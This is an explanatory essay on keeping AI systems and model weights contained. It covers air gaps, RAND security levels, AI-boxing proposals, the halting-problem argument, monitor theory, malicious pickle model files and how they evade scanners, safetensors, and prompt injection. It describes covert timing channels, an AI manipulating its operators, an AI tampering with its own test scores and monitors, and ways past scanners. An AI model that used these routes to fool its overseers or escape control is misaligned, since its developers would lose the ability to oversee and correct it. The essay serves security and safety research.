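
Google Cloud sells its Gemini models for use on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers run on their own premises. The US government has authorised the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret work. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, reviewed in April 2026, lists a Gemini search product for agents among the services that the Defense Department has authorised for classified data. The company has also worked with the US Air Force on a Google Cloud appliance that troops can carry to places with poor connections and use for work up to the Secret level.

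Commercial customers can buy a similar arrangement. StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* is an announcement from Cirrascale, a cloud company that offers Gemini in connected or fully air-gapped form. Google says that customers who had to keep their data on their own premises could previously use only open-source models, and usually had to assemble them into a working system themselves. Anyone who has downloaded an open-source model can still run it offline without the developer's involvement.

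Cirrascale wrote in its announcement that the tradeoff between control over data and access to frontier AI "is over". That is fair for the choice of model, but a model without a network can't search the web, use an outside service or download a software package. It has only the information in its training data and whatever staff have imported since. The developer can't repair it remotely or watch for misuse, so the customer has to do the monitoring, and every new version has to come in through the crossings described above.

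These products protect the customer's data from the outside world. The developer also worries about theft of the weights, because each on-premises installation puts another copy in a building the developer does not run. Google relies partly on confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it.

### Air gaps for model weights

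The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from the US research organisation RAND (2024). Its five security levels match sets of precautions to increasingly capable attackers. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, while SL5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At SL5, all weights not in production use sit on a completely isolated network, and strict rules on data transfer prevent even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room. RAND also asks for eight independent layers of security at SL5, twice as many as at SL4.

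RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Its experts disagreed widely about what SL5 would require. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach that level.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026, turns SL5 into engineering requirements. They belong to a task force of engineers and security specialists that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Their design has an air-gapped network for developing and running models, which contains smaller "weight enclaves" for the machines that handle the weights directly. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively. AI models that write and run their own experiments do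 so in confined environments elsewhere on the air-gapped network.

Hardware restricts how fast data can leave an enclave, which protects the weights because they are far larger than any output people need. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, a cap of about 25,000 bits a second would stretch a theft over the link to ten years. The link could still carry roughly 500 words of uncompressed text a second. A single agent can write several dozen words a second, so this is enough for the full output of perhaps ten or twenty agents. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only the results. RAND's experts had disagreed about such caps, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work.

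Any larger transfer from an enclave must go on encrypted physical media. A company that trains one model at several sites might need couriers to carry drives between them every day, and according to the draft, such training may be infeasible. The rule also means relying on a person with a drive again, though a second authorised person must now watch them.

Computers also give off physical signals that can cross an air gap. In laboratory demonstrations, these signals have typically carried between a few bits and a few thousand bits of data a second, over distances from centimetres to tens of metres. The draft requires shielded rooms to block them.

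A bandwidth cap does little to protect the know-how behind the models, the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). This know-how exists in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can pass on parts of it in a short conversation.

Thiergart and colleagues list models that try to copy themselves out among the threats, but the first draft has no measures specific to such models. It relies on defences against foreign states also working against them. The overlap is large for theft of weights, since a bandwidth cap works the same way whoever is sending the weights.

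### Tests inside the gap

An air gap is much less adequate when the model inside it is being tested. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) argues that disconnecting an advanced AI from the internet does nothing to protect "the integrity of tests being performed". The model might still alter its own scores, tamper with the systems that monitor it, or modify the hardware in a way that outlasts the test. Preventing this requires further barriers inside the isolated laboratory, between the model and the systems that measure it.

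Stuxnet similarly hid its rogue code from the engineers at its target, so inspecting their controllers would not have revealed it. Paganini (2026) describes an older example, Fast16, which the security company SentinelOne uncovered this year. Fast16 dates from 2005 and sabotaged high-precision calculation software by changing the results.

A false test result is also harder than malware to stop at the air gap. It may be a single number in a short, correctly formatted report that any inspection station would pass. The laboratory may rely on that number when deciding whether to connect the model to a network.

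## Proposals to box an advanced AI, 2010 to 2021

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed building advanced AI inside virtual worlds, where it could act freely without affecting the real world. Its makers would study it there and release it only if it turned out to be benign. Researchers call this kind of confinement boxing. Over the next decade they worked out several versions, mostly for superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human.

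### Virtual worlds and oracles

Chalmers called his ideal the leakproof singularity. The singularity is the hypothetical moment when machines start designing ever smarter machines. In his ideal, no action inside the simulation would affect anything outside it. He also wanted to keep information out of the simulation, because an AI that had read human texts could model our psychology and work out how to get itself released. The designers would also avoid quirks in the simulated world that might reveal that someone had made it. In one version, the AI's processing runs separately from the simulated physics, so an AI that dissected its simulated body would find no brain to improve.

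This isolation would make the AI much less useful, since an AI that knows nothing about people can't cure their diseases. Simulating anything like a physical world also takes enormous computing power. Chalmers conceded that merely watching the simulation lets information out, so a truly leakproof version is "impossible, or at least pointless". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes that phrase as typical of the field, where most researchers doubt that anyone can maintain confinement. Chalmers expected that a superintelligence would escape if it wanted to, but he still recommended virtual worlds for earlier systems because even a flawed box is almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body.

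In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed a less isolated arrangement, the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle can know a lot about the world and give useful advice, but people have to carry out its recommendations, which makes it slow and rules out jobs like running a factory. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that users could still fall into traps, give in to manipulation or become dependent on the oracle. The paper nevertheless calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. That seems right if the same system is compared with and without outputs other than answers, but people might act more readily on an AI's advice because they believe it is safely boxed.

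### Ten yes-or-no answers

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, treated Chalmers's problem as one of computer security. He classified levels of communication with a boxed AI by how much information is exchanged, and proposed a protocol near the restrictive end. Operators would ask only "safe questions", those with two roughly equally likely answers that people could also work out themselves. Experts could review each question beforehand. Each answer would be a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. But if people must be able to work out every answer themselves, the AI can do little more than save them time.

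Suppose we drop that last condition. Some chemists have 1,024 candidate drugs and want a boxed AI to choose one. They number the candidates and ask ten yes-or-no questions, one for each binary digit of the chosen number. There are

2¹⁰ = 1,024

possible sequences of answers, so the AI can pick any candidate but can't say anything else. The limit is the same if the chemists let each question depend on the previous answers. A page of text contains about 2,500 times as much information, so ten bits leave no room for a persuasive argument or a useful program.

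The limit holds only if nothing else about the answers varies. If the AI can also choose which second of a minute to reply in, each reply can take 2 × 60 = 120 forms, and ten replies can carry about 69 bits instead of 10. The operators could prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

However, the limit does not restrict the harm that can follow when people act on the answers. If one of the drugs causes cancer after twenty years and the AI can identify it, ten bits are enough to select it. The AI could also select it by mistake, with the same result. The chemists' protection therefore depends on which drugs they list and how carefully they test the one selected. Even a one-bit answer can be disastrous if the question is whether the AI is safe to release.

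The person who reads the output is part of the boundary. In the AI-box experiments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so the experiments are weak evidence, but Babcock and colleagues cited them and a replication as reason to think the human side of containment is difficult. They noted that a laboratory can screen and train the few people who need to deal with a boxed AI, but those people may face extremely clever trickery. An employee might also release the AI on principle, or open the box without realising it, for example by plugging in a cable.

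### Light, medium and heavy containment

Earlier authors had mostly assumed that the AI would find any weakness, so they accepted only measures that it could not get around even in theory. Babcock and colleagues called this heavy containment. Their examples were yes-or-no questions with shuffled answers, a data centre in an inaccessible place, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. They doubted that researchers would put up with such handicaps, especially if competitors did not.

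Babcock and colleagues described two less demanding levels of containment. Light containment has to be simple and convenient, and it includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment may require modestly more resources, as long as the total stays within the same order of magnitude. It could involve erasing what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs, having an outside supervisor watch in real time, or building special hardware, an approach later developed in the Guillotine design. By this classification, most sandboxes around today's coding agents are light containment, which Babcock and colleagues thought unlikely to hold a superintelligence. Every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they looked at had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.

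One proposal was to combine barriers of different types, since any single barrier may have a flaw. A programming language that prevents a program from introducing new code could form the inner layer, with a process sandbox around it, a virtual machine around that, and an air gap outside. The AI could not probe the second layer until it had broken the first, and the trick that broke the first would probably not work on the second. The outer layers would also contain tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down when they detect something suspicious. Tripwires are harder for the AI to find and disable there, so a failed escape attempt would risk a shutdown.

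The layers are less independent than they look if they all run on the same processor, as the Spectre attack later showed. AI also needs graphics processors, whose drivers are complicated and require low-level access to the machine. Babcock and colleagues were not sure how to deal with that.

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, took the idea of layers further, collecting more than fifty measures and arranging them like the defences of a nuclear power plant. He also proposed using a powerful AI as rarely as possible. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a thousand answers leave

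0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90,

a 90% chance of none. Ten thousand answers would leave only 37%. This calculation treats catastrophes as independent accidents. An AI that behaves well until it sees an opportunity doesn't fit that assumption, because its risk depends on which question it gets as well as on how many.

One of Turchin's suggestions for using the oracle less is to ask it once for the code of a simpler AI that searches for life-extending drugs. Counting the oracle's answers can mislead here, because that one answer is code that can then run outside the box any number of times.

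### A proof that containment is impossible

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that total containment is impossible in principle. They relied on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly in every case.

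Suppose we had a perfect tester, a program that could always determine whether a given program would stop on a given input. We could then write a second program that takes the code of any program and uses the tester to check whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If the result is yes, the second program runs forever, and if the result is no, it stops. When we give the second program its own code, it does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the tester can't be perfect.

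Alfonseca and colleagues imagined a test, Harm(R, D), that returns "true" if running program R on input D will harm people and "false" otherwise. For any program T with input I, they constructed a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and, if T stops, goes on to do something harmful. Running T by itself harms nobody. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T stops on input I.

No perfect test for harm can exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This result was applied to a superintelligence by assuming that it could simulate any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its operations harms people.

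The Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked, announced the result under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected the following month. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traced the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and denied that it ruled out practical work on safety.

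### Why the proof does not rule out a box

The proof is correct, but it concerns predicting what a program will do, and a virtual machine or an air gap isolates a program without predicting its behaviour. The proof also depends on successful isolation, since Alfonseca and colleagues say that running T can't harm anyone because a Turing machine, an idealised computer, "is isolated from the external world".

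The strong conclusion of "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021) follows from its definition of containment. A machine counts as containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A box that also blocks harmless actions does not meet this definition, even if it blocks every harmful one.

The 2021 version of "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" introduces the problem with a box that already works perfectly, and considers whether experts could then verify that the AI inside is harmless. Its proof therefore counts against a guaranteed method for deciding when to release an AI, which is a serious problem but a separate one from building the box. The 2016 version had claimed that containment itself was impossible, and the 2021 version changed this to "total containment".

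The proof also doesn't rule out a cautious checker, which rejects every program it can't prove harmless. Such a checker will reject some harmless programs, and the most cautious one rejects everything, but undecidability doesn't force it to approve a harmful program. The 2021 paper concedes that practical methods would have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". If the kind of harm is precisely defined, all the errors can be rejections of harmless programs, which reduce usefulness rather than safety.

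CSER emphasised that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. *On Controllability of AI* had already made the same point. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver contest, which aims to find the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method exists, but each fixed size can have its own method. When they wrote, about forty machines with five internal states remained unsettled. An online collaboration settled them in 2024, so hard individual cases can be solved with enough work. However, a language model is vastly larger than a five-state machine.

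CSER also suggested building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That has become less practical because coding agents are meant to write and run new programs. Verifying the container is a better option because it is a particular program that people wrote and can keep simple. CSER mentions that researchers have proved that an operating system was implemented correctly. Such a proof doesn't require anyone to understand the AI, but it covers only the channels included in the proof's model of the machine.

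Real computers are also finite, so the halting problem is solvable for them in principle. A computer with a fixed memory and no new input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. This is not much help in practice, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A time limit is more useful. If the sandbox stops every program after an hour, it doesn't matter whether the program would have run forever, although the program may still do harm within that hour.

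### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A checker has to decide before a program runs, whereas a monitor, such as a kernel or firewall, can watch the program and stop it just before it breaks a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules such a monitor could enforce, given that it can observe only the steps taken so far, not what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

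He proved that every enforceable rule is a safety property, meaning roughly that some particular bad thing never happens. Let σ be a run of the program, σ[..i] its first i steps, and P(σ) the statement that the run obeys the rule. For a safety property, if P(σ) is false, there must be some i such that

P(σ[..i]) is false, and stays false however the run continues.

The monitor then has a definite step at which to intervene, and it never stops a run that could still have turned out acceptable.

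Rules about access to files meet this condition, because a forbidden attempt is a single visible step. A rule that nobody should wait more than a minute for a printer also meets it, but a rule that nobody should wait forever does not, because any wait might still end. Rules about information flow do not meet it either, because whether a run leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have done if the secret had been different. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference therefore compares two runs, but a monitor can observe only one.

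A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example bars a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This rule would stop a coding agent from reading a password and then sending it out. Like the cautious checker, it would also block some harmless actions, such as downloading a package after reading the project.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, gives an example in which enforcement is much easier than prediction. A rule forbids programs from writing to the first 512 cells of a disk, which hold the code that starts the computer. No checker can always tell in advance whether a program will break this rule, because we could add a forbidden write to the end of any program, as in HaltHarm. But a monitor can enforce the rule by checking the address of each write and blocking any forbidden write.

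Hamlen and colleagues also found that Schneider's class was slightly too large, because it included some rules that no real monitor can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues later distinguished actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For instance, a monitor can observe that a minute has passed but can't prevent time from passing.

An enforcement mechanism may fail because it lacks computing power or because it can't observe the events that matter. Hamlen and colleagues point out that people often confuse these two problems. The halting-problem argument is about computing power, but for a boxed AI that gives advice, lack of observation seems the greater difficulty. In the case of the 1,024 drugs, the monitor observes ten permitted bits leaving the box, and the patients fall ill twenty years later. Better reasoning about the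 program would not let the monitor observe those illnesses.

### A testing tool or a lasting defence

Most of the people who designed these boxes did not expect them to last. Babcock and colleagues wrote that containment is "not a long-term solution for AI safety", and described it as a tool for developing AIs with better properties, such as corrigibility and value learning. A corrigible AI helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist. An AI with value learning learns what people value and works towards it. An AI with both properties would not need a box, but Babcock and colleagues thought developers were very unlikely to build one successfully on the first try.

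Yampolskiy also thought long-term confinement unlikely, and hoped his protocol would give researchers a little more time. Turchin considered eventual failure inevitable. He didn't think boxing could hold a superintelligence, so he recommended it as a way to prevent an AI from improving itself into one.

Containment arguably deserves a larger role. A partly effective box still limits the damage, whereas an AI whose values are almost right might be catastrophic if nothing restrains it. Alignment may also take decades, and a well-contained AI could do valuable work in the meantime. Turchin thought that many independent measures could give a relatively high probability of containing a human-level AI. Most of the pessimism in these proposals is about superintelligence, so it is a weaker argument against boxing earlier systems.

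But a box protects the world only from the AI inside it. Turchin warned that some developers would not use one, out of neglect or malice, and that a good box would be expensive. Containment can also hinder longer-term solutions that require an AI to learn what people value. The AI needs information about people to do this, and Babcock and colleagues acknowledged that the same information would help it manipulate its operators.

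## Model files: when loading data runs a program

An operator who lets a boxed AI send out data but not programs must tell the two apart. The operator can't do this from the bytes alone, because a computer stores both in the same form and in the same memory.

### One memory for numbers and instructions

Engineers programmed the earliest electronic computers by setting switches and plugging in cables. On ENIAC, an American machine of the 1940s, setting up a program and getting it working could take three weeks. The instructions were in the wiring, so no number in the machine could become an instruction.

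ENIAC's designers soon planned a successor that would keep its program in memory. In a 1946 report, *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, Arthur Burks, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann explained how one memory could hold both numbers and the machine's orders. This works if engineers write the orders as numbers and the machine "can in some fashion distinguish a number from an order".

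Almost every computer since then has worked this way, and whether a byte is an instruction depends on how the machine uses it. On an Intel processor, the byte 195 may be a shade of grey in a photograph or, if the processor reaches it while running a program, the instruction that ends a subroutine. Without this arrangement, nobody could download software, and a coding agent couldn't write any. But anyone who can get a computer to treat their data as instructions can control what it does.

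### Attempts to separate data from code

One remedy is for the operating system to let each page of memory be writable or executable, but not both. Incoming data has to go into a writable page, so the processor won't run it. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, adopted this rule in 2003, and Windows added a similar feature in 2004.

The rule is awkward for web browsers, which translate a page's scripts into processor instructions and run them immediately. The usual solution is to write the instructions, then switch the memory that holds them from writable to executable. Firefox began doing this for its script engine in 2016 but stopped on some systems in 2023 because it was too slow. More seriously, the rule covers only processor instructions. A program in Python, the main programming language for AI, is text that another program, the interpreter, reads and acts on, so the memory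 that holds the text never has to be executable.

Office documents have a similar problem with macros, small programs inside a document that automate chores such as filling in a form. For years attackers emailed documents with harmful macros, and readers had to decide whether to enable them. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. The change was sensible, but the block depends on where a file came from and covers only one kind of embedded program in one family of formats.

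A more general approach is language-theoretic security, or LangSec. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues proposed treating all the valid inputs to a program as a language with an exact grammar. The program should check a whole input against that grammar before acting on any of it. If the checks are instead scattered throughout the program, as is common, it may act on the beginning of a file before finding a fault at the end.

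The grammar also has to be simple. A program can check that a field contains eight digits just by counting, but to check that brackets match, it has to keep track of how many are still open. Some formats are as expressive as a programming language, and checking their validity can be as hard as the halting problem. Sassaman and colleagues argue that no amount of testing will make such a format safe to read. They also want any two programs that exchange data to interpret it identically, because an attacker can exploit the differences. There is a method for checking whether two readers accept the same inputs when the grammars are simple, but there can't be one for complicated grammars.

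### How a file format becomes a programming language

Suppose a drawing format allows only a list of lines with their coordinates. The viewer draws each line and stops. If the designers then add a way to repeat a shape a thousand times, and another to choose a layout based on the page's width, the drawing becomes a program and the viewer its interpreter, because the file's author now controls what the viewer does next and how often.

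PostScript, a format that many printers accept, was a programming language from the start. A PostScript document is a program that the printer runs to produce the pages.

The danger of such a program depends mostly on what the software reading the file allows it to do. A program that can only put marks on paper may do no worse than waste ink or run forever, but one that can also open files and use the network can do whatever the person who opened the file could do. Bugs in the reading software add another risk. Sassaman and colleagues describe attacks in which a carefully made input uses these bugs as a set of instructions that nobody designed. Even a format without commands can therefore end up running a program if the software that reads it is complicated enough.

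### Pickle files

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, arranged in tables called tensors. Developers share weights on sites such as Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). A file of weights looks safe because it should contain only numbers and their labels.

PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, saves them with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. The interpreter keeps a stack of unfinished pieces. To rebuild a table, the instructions might put a label on the stack, then some numbers, then combine them. When the interpreter reaches the instruction to stop, it returns whatever is on top of the stack.

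Some objects can't be rebuilt from stored values alone. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of an object that stores only a file name and has to read its weights from that file when loaded. Pickle therefore has instructions that import a function and call it with arguments taken from the pickle file. Whoever wrote the pickle file can choose almost any function Python can reach on the computer loading it. The function runs with the permissions of the person loading the model, before the model is used.

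A downloaded model can bring a program into a laboratory, and a model that an agent trains in a sandbox can carry a program out of the sandbox. The threat can also come from a colleague. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by mikaylagawarecki on PyTorch's developer forum, cites an intern at ByteDance who attacked a large training cluster partly by planting code in saved models.

### Why scanning is incomplete

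Hugging Face runs several scanners on pickle files and shows the results to users. Most scanners check the functions a file imports against a list. Some use a list of dangerous functions, so they miss any that aren't on it. Kellas and colleagues made two test models that got past two leading scanners. One used functions the scanners weren't set to flag, and the other called forbidden functions indirectly.

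Other scanners list the functions known to be safe and flag everything else. In tests by Qin and colleagues, one of these scanners, Fickling, flagged 99.6% of the harmless models it managed to scan. PickleScan, which combines the two kinds of list and is one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. False alarms are probably less common among typical models, because the sample consisted of files that Hugging Face's scanner had labelled unsafe or failed to give a result for. But among a much larger set of files with results, Hugging Face had marked about a third with "caution", which is too many for the warning to be very informative.

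A better list would not solve this, because the same function may be legitimate in one model and harmful in another. The scanner also has to find the instructions, which model files often wrap in an archive. If it unpacks the archive differently from PyTorch, it can miss instructions that PyTorch will run. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on files of this kind, and none could scan any of them. Sassaman and colleagues had warned about this mismatch between two readers.

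Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions step by step without carrying out the risky ones, and judges each imported function by how the file uses it. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and raised false alarms on 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but the malicious files used attacks the researchers already knew about, and an attacker can test new files against the scanner before uploading them. Because pickle files can run arbitrary code, the halting problem also rules out a perfect scanner.

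### PyTorch's restricted loader

Like the monitors Schneider studied, a loader can also enforce a rule while it reads a file. PyTorch has had a restricted loader since 2022. It reads pickle instructions but calls only the functions on a short list, which are enough to rebuild ordinary tables of weights. PyTorch (2025) made it the default in version 2.6, released that January.

The change broke some existing uses. Files that contain a complete model object, rather than just its weights, no longer load unless the user turns the restriction off. Other files load only if the user approves extra functions one at a time. Kellas and colleagues had examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories (model folders) that offered only pickle files. In 15.4% of them, at least one model would not load under the restriction. Some libraries turn the restriction off for their users so that their models keep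 working. One model loaded this way had over a million downloads, and anyone loading it had to rely on the scanners again.

Kellas and colleagues tried to reduce this conflict by generating a separate list for each library. Their tool analyzes a library's source code to work out which functions its models should need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. That is better than PyTorch's loader did, but about a fifth of the harmless models still failed to load. An attacker might also find a harmful use for the functions the list allows.

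The restricted loader is itself a trusted component, and it has had at least one serious flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that a specially made file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code even with the restriction on. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.

### A flat table of numbers

In 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that contains no instructions. According to the *safetensors* documentation, a file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of a header. The header is in JSON, a common text format for labelled data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, dimensions and the position of its data. The rest of the file is a block of numbers.

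A table with 2 rows and 3 columns of 32-bit numbers has 6 entries of 4 bytes each, so it takes 24 bytes. If we name it "table", the header is

`{"table":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

The offsets count from the start of the number block, and the second one is the position just after the last byte. The data therefore occupies bytes 0 to 23 of the block, and another table would start at 24. This header is 61 characters long, so without any padding the whole file is 93 bytes:

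| Bytes in the file | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | the number 61, the length of the header |
| 8 to 68 | the header |
| 69 to 92 | the six numbers, first row first |

The loader can check all of this before it uses any of the numbers. It rejects a header longer than 100 megabytes. It checks that 2 × 3 × 4 equals 24 − 0, that the tables follow one another without gaps or overlaps, and that the last one ends where the file ends. If someone changed 24 to 28 in our header, the file would not load.

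The header has no field for a function call. It may include extra notes, such as the name of the software that made the file, but only as plain text. This simplicity keeps the loader short. Hugging Face put its own at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for the software that reads HDF5, an older scientific format. However, safetensors can't store arbitrary objects, the feature that made pickle convenient.

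### The 2023 security review

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library, in cooperation with Hugging Face and Stability AI. Two consultants spent a week on the review in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten problems, none of high severity.

The most notable problem was that the loader did not check for extra data after the last table. Anyone could append data to create a file that was valid in two formats at once. One program might then load it as one model and another program as a different one. The consultants demonstrated the general trick with their report, which is both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive containing sample files. Hugging Face fixed the problem by making the loader reject extra data.

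Another problem came from JSON, whose standard doesn't specify how to handle duplicate labels. Hugging Face's loader rejected headers that contained them, but other JSON readers keep the first or last entry, so the same file could again produce different models. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON with a purpose-built binary header in the next version. Sassaman and colleagues had praised JSON in 2011 as close to their ideal, which suggests that a simple grammar isn't enough if the specification leaves some cases open. Safetensors still uses JSON. Its documentation forbids duplicate labels but notes that some readers may not enforce this.

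The consultants also found that the tool for converting old models to safetensors loaded them with unrestricted pickle. A malicious old file could therefore run its code during the conversion, even though the new file would be safe. Hugging Face addressed this by adding a warning and asking the user to confirm.

By the end of April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems. It withdrew its fix for the tenth, a minor problem with empty tables, because PyTorch itself produces such tables. The sponsors announced the result in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The review doesn't fully support that title, because it was only one week's work and had rated the library's handling of data as weak before the fixes. In the text, the sponsors were more careful. They reported that the reviewers had found no critical flaw that would let a file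 run code, and acknowledged that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

### How much pickle remains

Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face. In April 2026 it moved to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes work to let PyTorch itself save models in the format.

In March 2025, 44.9% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face still contained pickle files, according to Kellas and colleagues, and people downloaded from these repositories 2.1 billion times a month. Most of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so the figure doesn't show how often people loaded a pickle file. Qin and colleagues looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The two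 percentages are not directly comparable, because the earlier one includes repositories of all ages, but they are consistent with most new models avoiding pickle while many old files stay in use.

### The code that comes with a model

A model with an unusual design may need its own Python code, which its makers put in the same repository as the weights. PyTorch has a function that downloads a model along with this code. Until recently, the function could run code from an untrusted repository after showing only a warning. Since version 2.11, it asks the user to confirm first, according to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*. The user still has to decide whether to trust the code, usually without having read it.

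Chat models also come with a template that formats conversations for the model. Many templates use a small language with conditions and loops, so the software that fills them in is an interpreter and needs its own restrictions. A configuration file may also name bundled code for the loader to run, much as a project's settings can make a coding tool run commands when someone opens the folder. Loading a repository can therefore run a program on the user's computer even if all its weights are in safetensors.

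### What the numbers do

Even if the developer has dealt with these problems by using only safetensors files and trusted code, the loader checks the sizes and positions of the tables but not the values in them. According to Hugging Face's documentation, it does not even check whether every value is a proper number.

Those values determine how the model behaves. An agent's software uses the weights and the model's input to calculate the next piece of text, and some of that text becomes commands. If someone has trained the model to write insecure code in certain situations, that tendency is in the weights, and the file is still valid. A stricter grammar would not help, since nobody knows how to write one that accepts only the weights of well-behaved models. Developers can test the model, but only in the situations they think of. The text the model reads can also act as instructions, and it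 arrives after the loader has finished its checks.

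## Prompt injection: when a model treats text as instructions

An agent works from text that several parties wrote. The product's developer supplies standing rules, called the system prompt, and the user supplies a request. The agent then fetches web pages, files and messages, often from strangers. Software joins all of this into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats.

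Special tokens mark where the system prompt ends and where the user's turn or a web page begins, but they do not enforce those boundaries. A processor blocks the execution of memory marked as data, whereas a marker in a prompt is just another token in the model's calculation. The model has only learned in training to treat text differently depending on which marker precedes it. A sentence on a web page affects the next token through the same calculation as the user's request. Prompt injection works because the model, which usually treats the page as something to read, sometimes follows instructions on it.

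### The comparison with databases

Willison (2025) recalls in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he chose the name "prompt injection" in 2022 because programmers were repeating an old database mistake called SQL injection.

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. For example, a clinic's website might let staff search for patients by surname. A careless programmer might have the site paste whatever they type between quotation marks in the middle of a query and send the whole thing to the database as one string. This works for most names, but if someone searches for O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and the rest of the name as part of the query. Here the result is only an error, but an attacker can choose what comes after the quotation mark and so change the query.

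Researchers first studied prompt injection by users, who typed text meant to override the developer's rules. *AutoDojo*, a comparison of defences by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), credits Greshake and colleagues with introducing the indirect form in 2023. The attacker plants instructions in something the model will read later, without interacting with it directly. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

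The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested in 2023 that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). By December 2025 the agency thought this comparison was too optimistic. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of its technical directors, called the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists.

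### Why the database remedy doesn't carry over

The fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The clinic's website sends the query with a blank for the surname, then sends the surname separately. The query's structure is already fixed by then, so the surname can't change it. The database treats O'Brien, or anything an attacker types, as just a name. David C writes that it took a decade of break-ins and leaks for better habits to spread, but that SQL injection is now rare in websites.

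This works because SQL has a grammar, which lets the database determine what a query will do before it processes the surname. A language model has no such stage. Even if we delivered a web page separately from the request, the model would still have to put the page's tokens through the same calculation to summarise it. Some requests also require the model to follow instructions that it finds, such as when a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list.

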